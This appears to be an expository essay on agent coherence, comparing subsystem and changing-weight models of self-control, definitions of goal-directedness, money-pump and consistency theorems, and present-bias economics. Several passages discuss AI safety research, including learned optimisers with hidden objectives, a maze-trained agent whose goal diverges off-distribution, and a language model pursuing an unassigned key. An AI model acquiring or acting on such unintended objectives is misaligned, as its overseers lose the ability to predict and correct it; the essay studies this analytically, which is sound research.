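# Explicit Optimisation, Competing Subsystems and the Coherence of Agents

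## What is being compared

A person who resolves in the morning to skip dessert and eats it at night has acted against her own plan. Theories in philosophy, psychology and economics often explain such lapses by dividing the person into subsystems that each evaluate or propose actions by their own standard and compete to control what she does. By contrast, an agent that chooses by explicit optimisation represents an objective, compares its options by that objective and takes the best one it finds. Because it has a single standard, people often expect it to behave more coherently than a human.

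Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, rely on that expectation when they discuss neural networks that learn to run searches. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to make coherent objectives likely, but add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Answering that question requires a definition of "coherent", which has at least two meanings.

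### One dessert, two descriptions

A person can eat something unhealthy without lapsing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes Jimmy, who chooses a chocolate dessert over a bowl of dry Wheaties although he judges the cereal healthier. Health is one consideration among others, and he thinks the pleasure outweighs it. The dieter is different because she already weighed the pleasure at breakfast and decided against it. If she knew then that there would be chocolate cake and that she would be tired, and she learned nothing new during the day, then eating the cake is a failure of dynamic consistency. Dynamic consistency means carrying out the plan one preferred earlier when one has learned nothing new in between.

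One way to describe her is as two competing subsystems. A deliberate subsystem judges actions by their effect on her health, and it formed the intention. An impulsive subsystem responds to the food in front of her. There was no cake on the table at breakfast, so nothing opposed the intention. At nine in the evening the impulsive subsystem takes control and she eats, even though, on this account, her concern for her health is as strong as it was at breakfast.

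In the other description, she has one objective whose weights change. Suppose the cake gives her 6 units of pleasure and takes away 8 units of health. At breakfast she counts the pleasure once, gets 6 − 8 = −2, and plans to skip the cake. When it is within reach, she counts the pleasure double, gets 12 − 8 = 4, and eats it. Economists call this present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever is available immediately, beyond ordinary discounting of the future. Her choice changes because the weights change, without one part of her overruling another.

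Both accounts fit the two things we saw her do, and economists have written formal models of both kinds. One way to tell them apart would be to ask her at nine, while she is eating, what she thinks is best. If she says that she really shouldn't, that favours conflict. If she says that tonight it's worth it, her judgement has changed along with the weights. Real people say both, sometimes on the same occasion. Another test would be to raise the health cost to 13. She would then stop on the changing-weights account, since 12 − 13 is below zero, but would carry on if a purely impulsive subsystem were in full control. However, she would also stop on a milder conflict account, in which the deliberate subsystem can win back control by effort when enough is at stake. Commitment, which means removing or penalising one's own later options so that an earlier plan goes through, doesn't separate the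 accounts either, because she has a reason to throw the cake away after breakfast on both.

An agent is unitary if it has one evaluation of its actions, and modular if its action emerges from several. The dieter is modular on the conflict account and unitary on the changing-weights account, but she breaks her plan on both. So a single evaluator doesn't guarantee consistency over time unless it also stays the same.

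### Three questions and four cases

A more precise claim requires a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that better outcomes get higher numbers. The cake scores were a small example. Doubling them all, or adding 10 to each option's total, would not change her choices.

Coherence of behaviour means that choices do not contradict one another, given a stated way of describing the options. The description matters because it can determine whether two choices conflict. The dieter's choices conflict even if cake-when-rested and cake-when-tired count as different options, but only because her morning plan was already about cake-when-tired. Without that plan, she could refuse the first and take the second without contradiction. Coherence of goals is a different property, which requires the aims that produce the choices to fit into one stable ranking or trade-off.

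Discussions of rational agents often conflate three questions: whether the agent's choices are consistent, whether there is one goal behind them, and whether anything inside the system computes with that goal. The possible answers to the first two questions combine to give four cases, each with a familiar example.

| | One goal | Several goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent behaviour** | A chess program that picks each move by its estimated chance of winning | A committee that adds up its members' scores with fixed weights |
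| **Inconsistent behaviour** | A noisy maximiser, such as a mouse that heads for the cheese four times in five | The dieter |

The committee is the case people tend to forget. One member cares about the cost of a new building, another about how it looks, a third about the commute. Each of them scores every proposal, and the chair adds up the scores with weights that never change. The totals are ordinary numbers, so the committee cannot rank A over B, B over C and C over A. An outsider who saw only the decisions would take them for the work of one person with one settled trade-off. The members' aims are several, and the rule makes them cohere. (Plenty of voting rules don't manage this; majority votes taken pair by pair can go round in a circle.)

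The noisy maximiser has no internal conflict. Its goal never changes, but it sometimes makes mistakes in acting on it, so in the same situation it goes left on one occasion and right on another. The dieter counts as having several goals on either account of her, because the word "stable" in the definition rules out switching from one trade-off to another as well as holding two standards at once.

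The table does not show whether anything inside a system computes with the goal. A chess program that looks ahead through possible continuations plainly does this. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses a harder case, the policy network of DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, which plays at a high level even without the tree search that normally accompanies it. "It wants to win at Go" describes the network's play very well, and a mechanical description would be little more than a huge list of weights. Yet the network only responds to the current position. Two systems in the same cell of the table can therefore choose their moves in completely different ways.

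### Goals inferred from behaviour

Behaviour is goal-directed if it changes with circumstances so as to bring about an outcome. Researchers have tried to define this precisely either by what a system does or by how it works. Most of the behavioural definitions draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that treating something as having beliefs and desires is justified when it helps to predict what that thing will do.

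Orseau and his co-authors turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They watch a triangle move around a grid that holds four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a "device", a fixed table determines its next move from its last move and the kind of cell it is facing. If it is an "agent", it heads for one of the balloons by a best route, with some rate of error. They start from even odds and use Bayes' rule to shift them towards whichever description makes the observed path more probable. A triangle that switches balloons midway still counts as an agent, as long as it switches rarely. By this standard, the dieter could be fully goal-directed both at breakfast and at nine, with a different goal each time.

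*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a graded version. Suppose a mouse in the middle of a corridor sees cheese at one end, equally likely to be left or right, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. To score the mouse, the method is to take the most random behaviour that reaches each possible level of success at getting the cheese, and pick the one that best predicts the mouse's moves. Here the best predictor also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log probability for the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, about −0.50. Predicting by coin toss gives ln 0.5, about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69.

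This mouse is the noisy maximiser from the table. It scores low because its behaviour provides less evidence of a goal, not because its goal is weaker than the perfect mouse's, and MacDermott and colleagues say the score should be read this way. The score also depends heavily on which outcomes one measures. A mouse hunting for something nobody measured would look aimless. If one scores systems against their own actions, every deterministic system comes out perfectly goal-directed, since any behaviour fits some utility function when the choice of function is free enough.

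Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that measures of this general kind are based only on what a system actually does. A rock may stop the water in a pipe only because it happens to be the right size. They propose instead that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. In their example, a mouse on ice slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The mouse therefore finds the cheese in 70 per cent of trials if it tries to go right, and in 30 per cent if it tries to go left. If the experimenter moves the cheese mostly to the left, and the mouse has the chance to learn this, a mouse that is after cheese starts going left.

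The definition has an awkward consequence, which Kenton and his co-authors accept. If a thermostat's heater started cooling instead, the thermostat would keep switching it at the wrong times, so the thermostat alone is not an agent, though it forms one together with the engineers who would have redesigned it. The same applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The policy is frozen after training and generally cannot adapt, so the agent is the training process. Even a reader who finds this odd can accept that adaptation sometimes happens in whatever built a system rather than in the system itself.

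### Goals located inside the system

Structural definitions classify a system by its internal mechanism. For Hubinger and colleagues, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They argue that inputs and outputs alone cannot show whether a system meets this definition. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no search, because its designer did the searching. AlphaGo's policy network would not count either, unless training had built a search into its layers, which they think can happen in neural networks.

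Behavioural and structural definitions can disagree in either direction. A purely reactive Go network easily passes a test like Orseau's. A planner that searches extensively using a very inaccurate map of its surroundings is structurally an optimiser, but its behaviour may look almost random. A frozen planner still searches for the best plan on every move, but it fails Kenton's test because it cannot learn that its actions now have different effects.

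Even when an agent is using an objective, its behaviour may not reveal which one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same moves in every training maze. The two objectives lead to different moves only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

### What the evidence can settle

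Records of choices mainly show whether behaviour is consistent, and they are enough to show this if the investigator has decided in advance what counts as the same option. Repeated observations help, because from one evening we cannot tell a dieter who slipped once from a dieter whose standards shift every night at nine, and the noisy maximiser only looks like a maximiser over many trials. The records show little about how the choices came about.

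To find out whether one goal lies behind a system's choices, we have to change the circumstances, for example by moving the mouse's cheese or painting the doors blue, and see what the system keeps aiming at. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that this testing can ever be finished, because there is always a finer description of the goal left to test. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and it might or might not go for cheese it could only eat tomorrow. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems right about identifying the exact goal but too strong about the comparison here, because we can learn that the dieter's breakfast plan and her evening choice follow different trade-offs without knowing the exact content of either.

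Changed circumstances can also expose a goal that nobody assigned. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, move through small mazes to a goal square. Some mazes contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. They conjecture that the instruction competes with an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. A habit of moving towards keys, without any goal, would produce the same figures.

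Finding out whether anything inside a model computes with a goal requires evidence from inside the model, and that evidence is easy to overstate. Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The better probes identified about 70 per cent of the cells correctly. On average, 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal in the reconstructed one, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been mistakes about where things were. Some of that 58 per cent is probably luck, because an inaccurate reconstruction will make some wrong moves optimal, especially in an open grid, where two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal.

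Probes may also pick up something other than a goal. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish language models fine-tuned on a sparse training signal from those fine-tuned on a dense one, and it also worked on a second dataset. This shows that the training signal leaves a detectable trace, but interpreting that trace as goal-directedness depends on their definition, which ties having a goal to doing well on sparse rewards. Probes may also miss a difference in goals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier that saw only the raw weights could not tell which task a network had learned. They take this as a sign that systems do not store goals in any standard form. Results from the raw weights of tiny networks are weak evidence for such a general claim, though the warning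 against expecting one signature for all goals is fair.

Being able to read information out of a system doesn't show that the system uses it. Arghal and colleagues tried to test whether the model uses its map by replacing its internal activity with activity from a maze in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. When they did this in a single layer, at the positions where their probes had read the map, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and then only at the maze text or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the maze text is close to giving it a different maze. The result confirms that the layout affects the moves, but leaves open whether the model uses the map the probes found to choose them.

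## What consistency theorems say about goals

Several theorems connect consistent choices to a utility function, and people often cite them as a reason to expect that a capable agent will act as if it had one goal. People disagree about what the theorems show, though not about the theorems themselves. Much of the disagreement depends on how one describes the agent's options.

### Four axioms and a utility function

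The best-known theorem is due to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and it concerns preferences between gambles. Suppose a woman may spend Saturday in the mountains, on the beach or at home, and a gamble gives each of these some probability. Her preferences have to meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, she either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
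- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then she would give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of X is high enough, and would keep Y when the chance of Z is high enough.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she still prefers X after someone adds the same chance of getting Z instead to both.

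Her preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities.

The numbers come from her own choices. Suppose she likes the mountains best and home least, and assign the mountains 1 and home 0. Continuity guarantees that there is some probability at which she is indifferent between the beach for certain and a gamble between the mountains and home. If that happens at a 70 per cent chance of the mountains, the beach gets 0.7. Independence then lets us replace the beach with that gamble wherever it occurs. An even chance of the beach or home is therefore worth 0.35, so she would prefer a 40 per cent chance of the mountains, with home otherwise. The three numbers predict her choice between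 any two gambles over these outcomes.

This result strongly constrains the structure of her preferences, but not what they are about. She could rank gambles by the average length of the places' names and still satisfy every axiom. She also doesn't need to do any arithmetic. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) distinguishes the claim that an agent calculates expected utilities from the weaker claim that it acts as if it did. The theorem supports only the weaker claim, so it cannot show that an agent is an explicit optimiser.

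### The money pump

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent who breaks them can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 for any swap it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can offer it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and the agent will pay 1 each time. It then holds A again but is 3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

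Foresight blocks this version, as Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose the agent knows that exactly three offers are coming. It can see that it would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave it with A at a total cost of 3. Refusing the second would leave it with C at a cost of 1, and it prefers C to A. It therefore makes only the first swap.

The trader can get round this by asking for money at the start. He offers to go away for 1, leaving the agent with A. If the agent refuses, he will offer B for A at no charge, and if it refuses again, C for A at no charge. The agent knows that it would accept C at the last step, so the middle step is a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first step is therefore a choice between B and A-minus-1. The agent prefers A to B even after paying 1, so it pays to keep what it already had.

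### Axioms without a pump

Cyclic preferences are only one way of violating the axioms, and the argument is weaker for other violations. Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that dreads C so much that it will pay a penny to avoid any chance of C, however small. This may be foolish, but the agent gets rid of a risk in return, so it does not face a guaranteed loss.

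Completeness is more contested. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks his readers to imagine choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither, even after a dollar is added to the egg. If she were indifferent between the egg and the album, she would prefer the egg with the dollar. She instead has what philosophers call a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. In the attempted money pump, she starts with the egg, is offered the album in exchange, and is then offered the egg back for the album and a dollar. Her preferences permit both swaps, and if she makes both, she ends up with the same egg and one dollar less.

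Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, answers that her preferences don't require her to make both trades, and that she can protect herself with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the free egg, she refuses the egg that costs a dollar and keeps the album. She doesn't prefer that egg to the album, so refusing it leaves her no worse off by her own standards. Thornley proves that the policy never makes an agent act against a strict preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them.

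Gustafsson rejects policies that take earlier refusals into account, because he assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead. That assumption is debatable as a claim about rationality, and it seems to me a weak prediction of what capable agents will do, because remembering one refusal is easy.

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work on artificial agents, but he does not argue for this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees with Thornley, citing a formal choice rule that Petersen published in 2023, which protects agents with incomplete preferences from every money pump.

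The gap matters beyond this one axiom, because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving between any two situations and never loses money on a round trip. If it would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, then it would not go from C back to A for free. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much weaker than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. Shah agreed that his set-up assumes completeness, since it gives the agent a price for every move.

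### Afriat's test for purchases

A money pump starts from preferences that we already know. In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat supplied a test that needs only shopping records. A shopper who buys one basket when another would have cost no more reveals that she likes the first at least as much, and strictly more if the other would have cost less. Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases fits a utility function that rises with the quantity of goods exactly when no chain of these comparisons that leads back to its starting basket includes a strict preference.

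Suppose apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and she buys two apples and four loaves for 10. The next week apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1, and she buys four apples and two loaves, again for 10. In each week the other week's basket would have cost 8. She has revealed a strict preference for each basket over the other, so no utility function of this kind fits her choices. If prices had never changed, she would have passed the test whatever she bought, so passing means little unless prices vary in a way that makes failure possible.

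Without the condition that more is better, a utility function that gives every basket the same number would fit any set of purchases.

Stronger conditions on the utility function give a stricter test. Suppose she buys four loaves when bread costs 1 and five when it costs 2. She passes Afriat's test, because five loaves would have cost more than she spent in the first week. But suppose a trader sold her each week's loaves and bought the other week's quantity, both at the current price. The trader would lose 1 in the first week and gain 2 in the second. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) defines a money pump this way, and shows that records without a money pump fit a utility function in which unspent money has a constant value. Her records don't fit, because the fifth loaf was worth at most 1 to her in the first week and at least 2 in the second. A pay rise between the two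 weeks might explain the change. Whether her purchases count as consistent therefore depends on which utility functions the investigator allows.

### The twitching robot

If any utility function is allowed, all behaviour counts as consistent. Shah made this argument in 2018 with the example of a robot that twitches. The robot isn't trying to twitch as often as possible, and it would do nothing to stop someone switching it off. Yet its twitching maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history of the world in which the robot makes exactly the movements it does make, and 0 to every other history. The same construction works for a rock. Since everything maximises some utility function but not everything is goal-directed, maximising a utility function does not entail being goal-directed.

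Bales uses a similar construction to excuse a victim of the money pump. Someone trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, and pays a penny each time. Her preferences look cyclic, but she may value a banana at time 1 above an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 above a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 above a carrot at time 3. On that description, she got something she preferred for each penny.

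*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Katja Grace, 2021) gives an everyday example of this. A traveller pays to go to Paris and then pays to come home. She is back where she began with less money, but nobody thinks the airline has exploited her.

A record of choices can break the axioms only if the same outcome appears in it more than once. If each outcome is defined to include the time and everything that happened before, no outcome appears twice, so the record can't break the axioms.

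### How finely to describe an outcome

Consistency can be tested empirically only after someone decides which differences to ignore. If only the fruit and the money matter, then it makes no difference when the woman has an apple, and ending with her own apple and three pennies fewer leaves her worse off by any utility function that values money. But the decision has to suit the agent. Describing the traveller only by her location and bank balance would make her look inconsistent too.

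Grace mentions an agent that always takes whichever option is labelled "A". Its choices look perfectly consistent when the options are described by their labels, but an observer who describes them by their contents and swaps the labels sees the agent take an apple over a pear and then a pear over an apple.

Gustafsson proposes, as a general rule, treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He considers someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. She might defend these preferences by saying that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. Gustafsson lets her count the cowardice as part of the outcome, but not the mere fact that the alternative was different.

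The rule requires us to decide first what it is reasonable to care about, so it is more useful for judging an agent than for predicting one. For prediction, Bales would restrict the possible utility functions using what we know or can guess about the agent. We might know how its makers trained it, for example, or presume that successful agents have fairly simple goals. He would also restrict the beliefs we can attribute to the agent, because odd beliefs, like odd desires, can make any behaviour look rational. For example, someone might throw money into a river because they think it will come back tenfold.

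Once we make such a restriction, an agent can fail a consistency test, and we learn something when it passes. But much of what we then know about the agent's goal comes from the restriction. For example, if we know that an agent cares only about fruit and money, we already know most of what it wants.

### Pressure towards consistency

Grace accepts that any behaviour could belong to a consistent agent, but denies that this makes consistency irrelevant to what agents are likely to do. Even if an observer can invent a utility function that fits some behaviour, the agent may still be inconsistent by its own standards. She imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 a week to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. The program may have wanted exactly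 that sequence, but if its internal preferences are for a membership, a better membership and more money, and it weighs them differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

Her other example is two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are still, but we expect the second one to drive off once the argument is over.

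Grace expects agents that reform to end up with preferences close to their original ones. An agent that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting some complicated sequence of trades. She also expects reform to make agents more goal-directed on average, because an agent that sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it wastes effort.

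Shah answers that this argument assumes an agent that already cares about something. In his exchange with Thornley, he says that consistency theorems cannot justify that assumption, although other arguments might. Grace largely agrees, since she doubts that the pressure applies to a creature with nothing like preferences. Their positions are compatible because Grace is describing how an agent with conflicting aims may change, while Shah is addressing whether capability alone gives an agent aims.

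It is unclear how strong the pressure towards consistency is. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Grace writes that to reform itself, an agent must be able to detect the conflict in its preferences, face a realistic enough loss to care about, respond to that loss by wanting to become consistent, and be able to alter its preferences. Outsiders such as its makers can also push it towards consistency. She notes that humans remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

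Bales gives reasons to think that this pressure will often leave agents inconsistent. Company boards work in highly competitive markets and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. To exploit a cycle, someone has to know about it and possess the right goods. Lying or making threats will often be easier, and consistent preferences do not protect against either. Removing inconsistencies also takes effort that an agent could spend on other things, such as understanding the stock market.

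He also describes an agent that might resist reform. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor. A consistent successor has to lack one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. It would then pay to get A rather than C, which the original agent considers worse. This is a difficulty for Grace's mechanism, because an agent with cyclic preferences has no neutral standard for choosing which one to drop. Bales concludes that advanced systems will probably move towards expected-utility maximisation without reaching it, and will come closest in situations they often meet or where exploitation is a serious risk.

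### When a utility model is worth using

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez concedes that the twitching robot maximises a utility function but asks whether anyone would want to describe it that way. He proposes that a system is goal-directed when the most efficient way to predict it is to treat it as maximising expected utility. One could predict a chess program by working through its source code by hand, but it is much quicker to ask what one would play in order to win. A program that prints "twitch" over and over is enough to predict the robot. A program that modelled the whole world and then searched for the highest-utility action would be far longer and predict no better.

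Shah objects that this proves too much. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by supposing that the laptops want something, but they have no reason to fear a laptop takeover of the world. The objection works if efficiency is measured by an observer's time and effort, which depend on what the observer knows. Program length depends less on the observer, since switching programming languages changes it by at most a fixed amount. For a simple system, though, that amount may be larger than the difference being measured.

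Fernandez's test resembles Orseau's comparison of agents and devices, and it handles the robot well. It is less able to distinguish one goal from several, because the committee with fixed weights may be easiest to predict with a single utility function. So consistent choices, under a description fixed in advance, are evidence of one stable trade-off, whether it comes from one aim or several.

### One goal with noise or limited computation

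An ideal agent that has one fixed utility function and always takes the best option is consistent by definition. Real agents make mistakes. Suppose an agent ranks A above B above C but, like the mouse in the corridor, gets each paired choice wrong one time in five. In a round of one choice between each pair, it produces a cycle if it gets only A against C wrong (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128) or only the other two wrong (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032), which adds up to 16 per cent of rounds. Tossing a coin for every choice would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of rounds, so a single round is weak evidence of whether the agent has a goal. Over many rounds, the noisy agent usually takes A over C, while an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A keeps taking C.

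Some apparent noise in human judgements comes from the way people are asked for them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the common practice of making people state a preference between every pair of options when AI systems are trained on their judgements. Someone who cannot compare two options has to pick one anyway, so a fully rational person can appear to be making errors.

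Limited computation causes inconsistency even without random error. Bales notes that maximising expected utility becomes intractable when an agent describes the world finely enough, so a real agent has to use coarser descriptions or approximate. A chess program that searches four moves ahead may send a knight to take a pawn, find on its next turn that the knight will be trapped, and bring it back. It reversed its plan because its search reached one move further, not because its objective changed or its opponent did something unexpected. Whether this breaks dynamic consistency depends on whether finishing a calculation counts as learning something new.

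An agent can also become consistent in a way that makes it worse at achieving its goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises the possibility of agents that obey the axioms but give up on doing even approximately well by their original utility function. For example, a delivery driver who always visits her stops in alphabetical order is consistent, but her routes are much longer than necessary. Another driver spends whatever time she has each morning looking for a short route. She may deliver the same parcels in a different order on Tuesday than on Monday, but she will usually finish earlier than the first driver.

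## Formal models of temptation and immediate gratification

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its background paper on the economist Richard Thaler's Nobel prize, describes self-control problems as keeping people from carrying out their best plans even if they can compute them. The dieter has this kind of problem, whereas a chess program that searches too few moves ahead plans badly because it cannot compute a better plan. Economists have modelled self-control problems since the 1950s. Some of their models give a person one objective that changes over time, and others give her two objectives at once, but several of these models predict the same choices.

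### Weights that depend on delay

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines a man with a fixed stock of goods to consume over a number of years. The man weights the utility he would get at each date and chooses the plan with the highest weighted total. Strotz asks whether the man will keep to this plan if he is free to reconsider it and the future turns out as he expected.

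With separate dates instead of Strotz's continuous time, the man at date τ maximises the sum, over all dates t, of

λ(t − τ) × u(c_t)

where c_t is what he consumes at date t, u(c_t) is the utility he gets from it at the time, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the date is. Strotz illustrates this with champagne on 26 September. A man may look forward to it because that is his birthday, which is as good a reason in August as it was in January. He may also give it little weight because it is months away, and that reason weakens as the day approaches.

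Strotz proved that the man will confirm his original plan at every later date only if λ(t − τ) = k^(t − τ) for some constant k, so that each extra year of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion. The relative weight of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so he has no reason to change how he divides his goods between them. With any other pattern of weights, he will generally want to revise the plan even though he has learned nothing new. He is then an explicit optimiser at every date, but he breaks his plans because his objective changes slightly from one date to the next.

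A person who doesn't notice that he keeps abandoning his plans becomes what Strotz calls a spendthrift. If he does notice, he can bind himself in advance, or he can choose the best plan among those he will follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning. Strotz himself chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He thought people would bind themselves more often if the future were less uncertain, because uncertainty makes them willing to pay to keep their options open.

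### A bias towards the present

Most behavioural economists now use a simpler set of weights, which *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) adapted from a 1968 model of altruism between generations. The weights on today, tomorrow and the days after are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, and β is the present bias, a number between 0 and 1 that applies once to everything that isn't immediate. Laibson calls the weights quasi-hyperbolic because they imitate the hyperbolic curves that psychologists had used to describe choices by animals and people.

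From today's point of view, the day after tomorrow counts δ times as much as tomorrow, because β applies to both days and cancels out. When tomorrow comes, the day after it counts only βδ times as much, and this extra β can reverse people's preferences.

Suppose a woman can have a reward of 60 on day 10 or 80 on day 11. If β = 0.6, the value Laibson used to draw his curve, and δ = 1, so that there is no other discounting, then today she values the rewards at 0.6 × 60 = 36 and 0.6 × 80 = 48, and she plans to wait. On day 10 the smaller reward is immediate and counts in full, while the larger is still worth only 48 to her, so she takes the 60.

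A second woman discounts exponentially, multiplying a reward's value by 0.7 for each day of delay. Today she values the 60 at 60 × 0.7¹⁰, about 1.69, and the 80 at 80 × 0.7¹¹, about 1.58. On day 10 the values are 60 and 56. She prefers the 60 at every date, so she is consistent, but she is so impatient that 60 ten days away is worth less than 2 to her. Both women take the 60 on day 10, so an observer who saw only that choice could not tell which of them had planned to wait for the 80.

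A trader could run a money pump on the first woman if she lacks foresight. If she holds a claim to the 60, she will pay 1 today to swap it for the 80, and another 1 on day 10 to swap back.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) compare two kinds of people with the same present bias. Naive people believe they will follow their current plans, while sophisticated people know exactly how biased they will be later.

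In their main examples, a cinema shows a mediocre film this Saturday, a good one in week 2, a great one in week 3 and a Johnny Depp film in week 4. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. The present-bias factor is one half, and there is no other discounting. In one example, the viewer has to write a report on one of the four Saturdays and misses that day's film. In the other, she has a coupon for a single film. The table gives the week in which she writes the report or uses the coupon.

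| | Writes the report | Uses the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| **No present bias** | Week 1 | Week 4 |
| **Naive** | Week 4 | Week 3 |
| **Sophisticated** | Week 2 | Week 1 |

The naive viewer puts off the report in week 1 because missing a film worth 3 now seems worse than missing one worth 5 next week, which counts as only 2.5. She reasons the same way on the next two Saturdays and ends up missing the Depp film. The sophisticated viewer works backwards. She knows that in week 3 she would put the report off again, because 8 is more than half of 13. So in week 2 she must either miss a film worth 5 now or miss the Depp film later, which counts as 6.5, and she writes the report. She foresees this in week 1, so she can see the mediocre film without risking the Depp film.

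With the coupon, the same foresight hurts her. She knows she would use it in week 3, when seeing the film is worth 8 and waiting is worth 6.5. In week 2, waiting would therefore be worth only 4, so she would see the film worth 5. In week 1, waiting for that film is worth 2.5, so she sees the mediocre film, which is worth 3. The naive viewer does better because she wrongly believes she can wait for the Johnny Depp film.

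The sophisticated viewer never breaks a plan, because she correctly expects to see the mediocre film in week 1. But even in week 1 she would prefer a coupon valid only in week 4, which she values at 6.5. An outsider could easily mistake her for an impatient but consistent person, because an exponential discounter with a weekly discount factor of 0.5 would also use the coupon in week 1.

When she writes the report can distinguish her from such a person. Suppose her employer moves the deadline from week 4 to week 3. In week 2 she would put the report off, because 5 is more than half of 8. In week 1 she foresees this, so she compares missing a film worth 3 now with missing one worth 8 later, which she counts as 4. She therefore writes the report in week 1, whereas with the longer deadline she waited until week 2. She was never going to use week 4, yet removing it has changed her choice between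 weeks 1 and 2. No fixed ranking of the weeks could produce this pattern. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out more generally that some behaviour rules out every time-consistent preference even when nobody buys a commitment device.

They also find that a very small bias can do great harm when it acts repeatedly. This happens only to naive people when the task is unpleasant, because they can keep putting it off, and only to sophisticated people when the task is pleasant, through the kind of backward reasoning that led to the wasted coupon.

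### The planner and the doers

Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, argue that changing preferences do not by themselves explain why anyone would commit to a choice in advance. They describe a man who prefers fish for dinner at three in the afternoon but meat at dinner time. If he shops at three and knows he will change his mind, it isn't obvious what he should buy. He has a reason to buy fish only if he thinks his afternoon preference is the right one. A man who always orders too much when he is hungry does have a reason to act on his afternoon preference, so it makes sense for him to phone in his order at three.

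They borrow Donald McIntosh's distinction between discontinuity of purpose, where preferences change over time, and incoherence of purpose, where a person has conflicting preferences at a single moment. In their view, Strotz modelled only discontinuity, and self-control requires incoherence as well.

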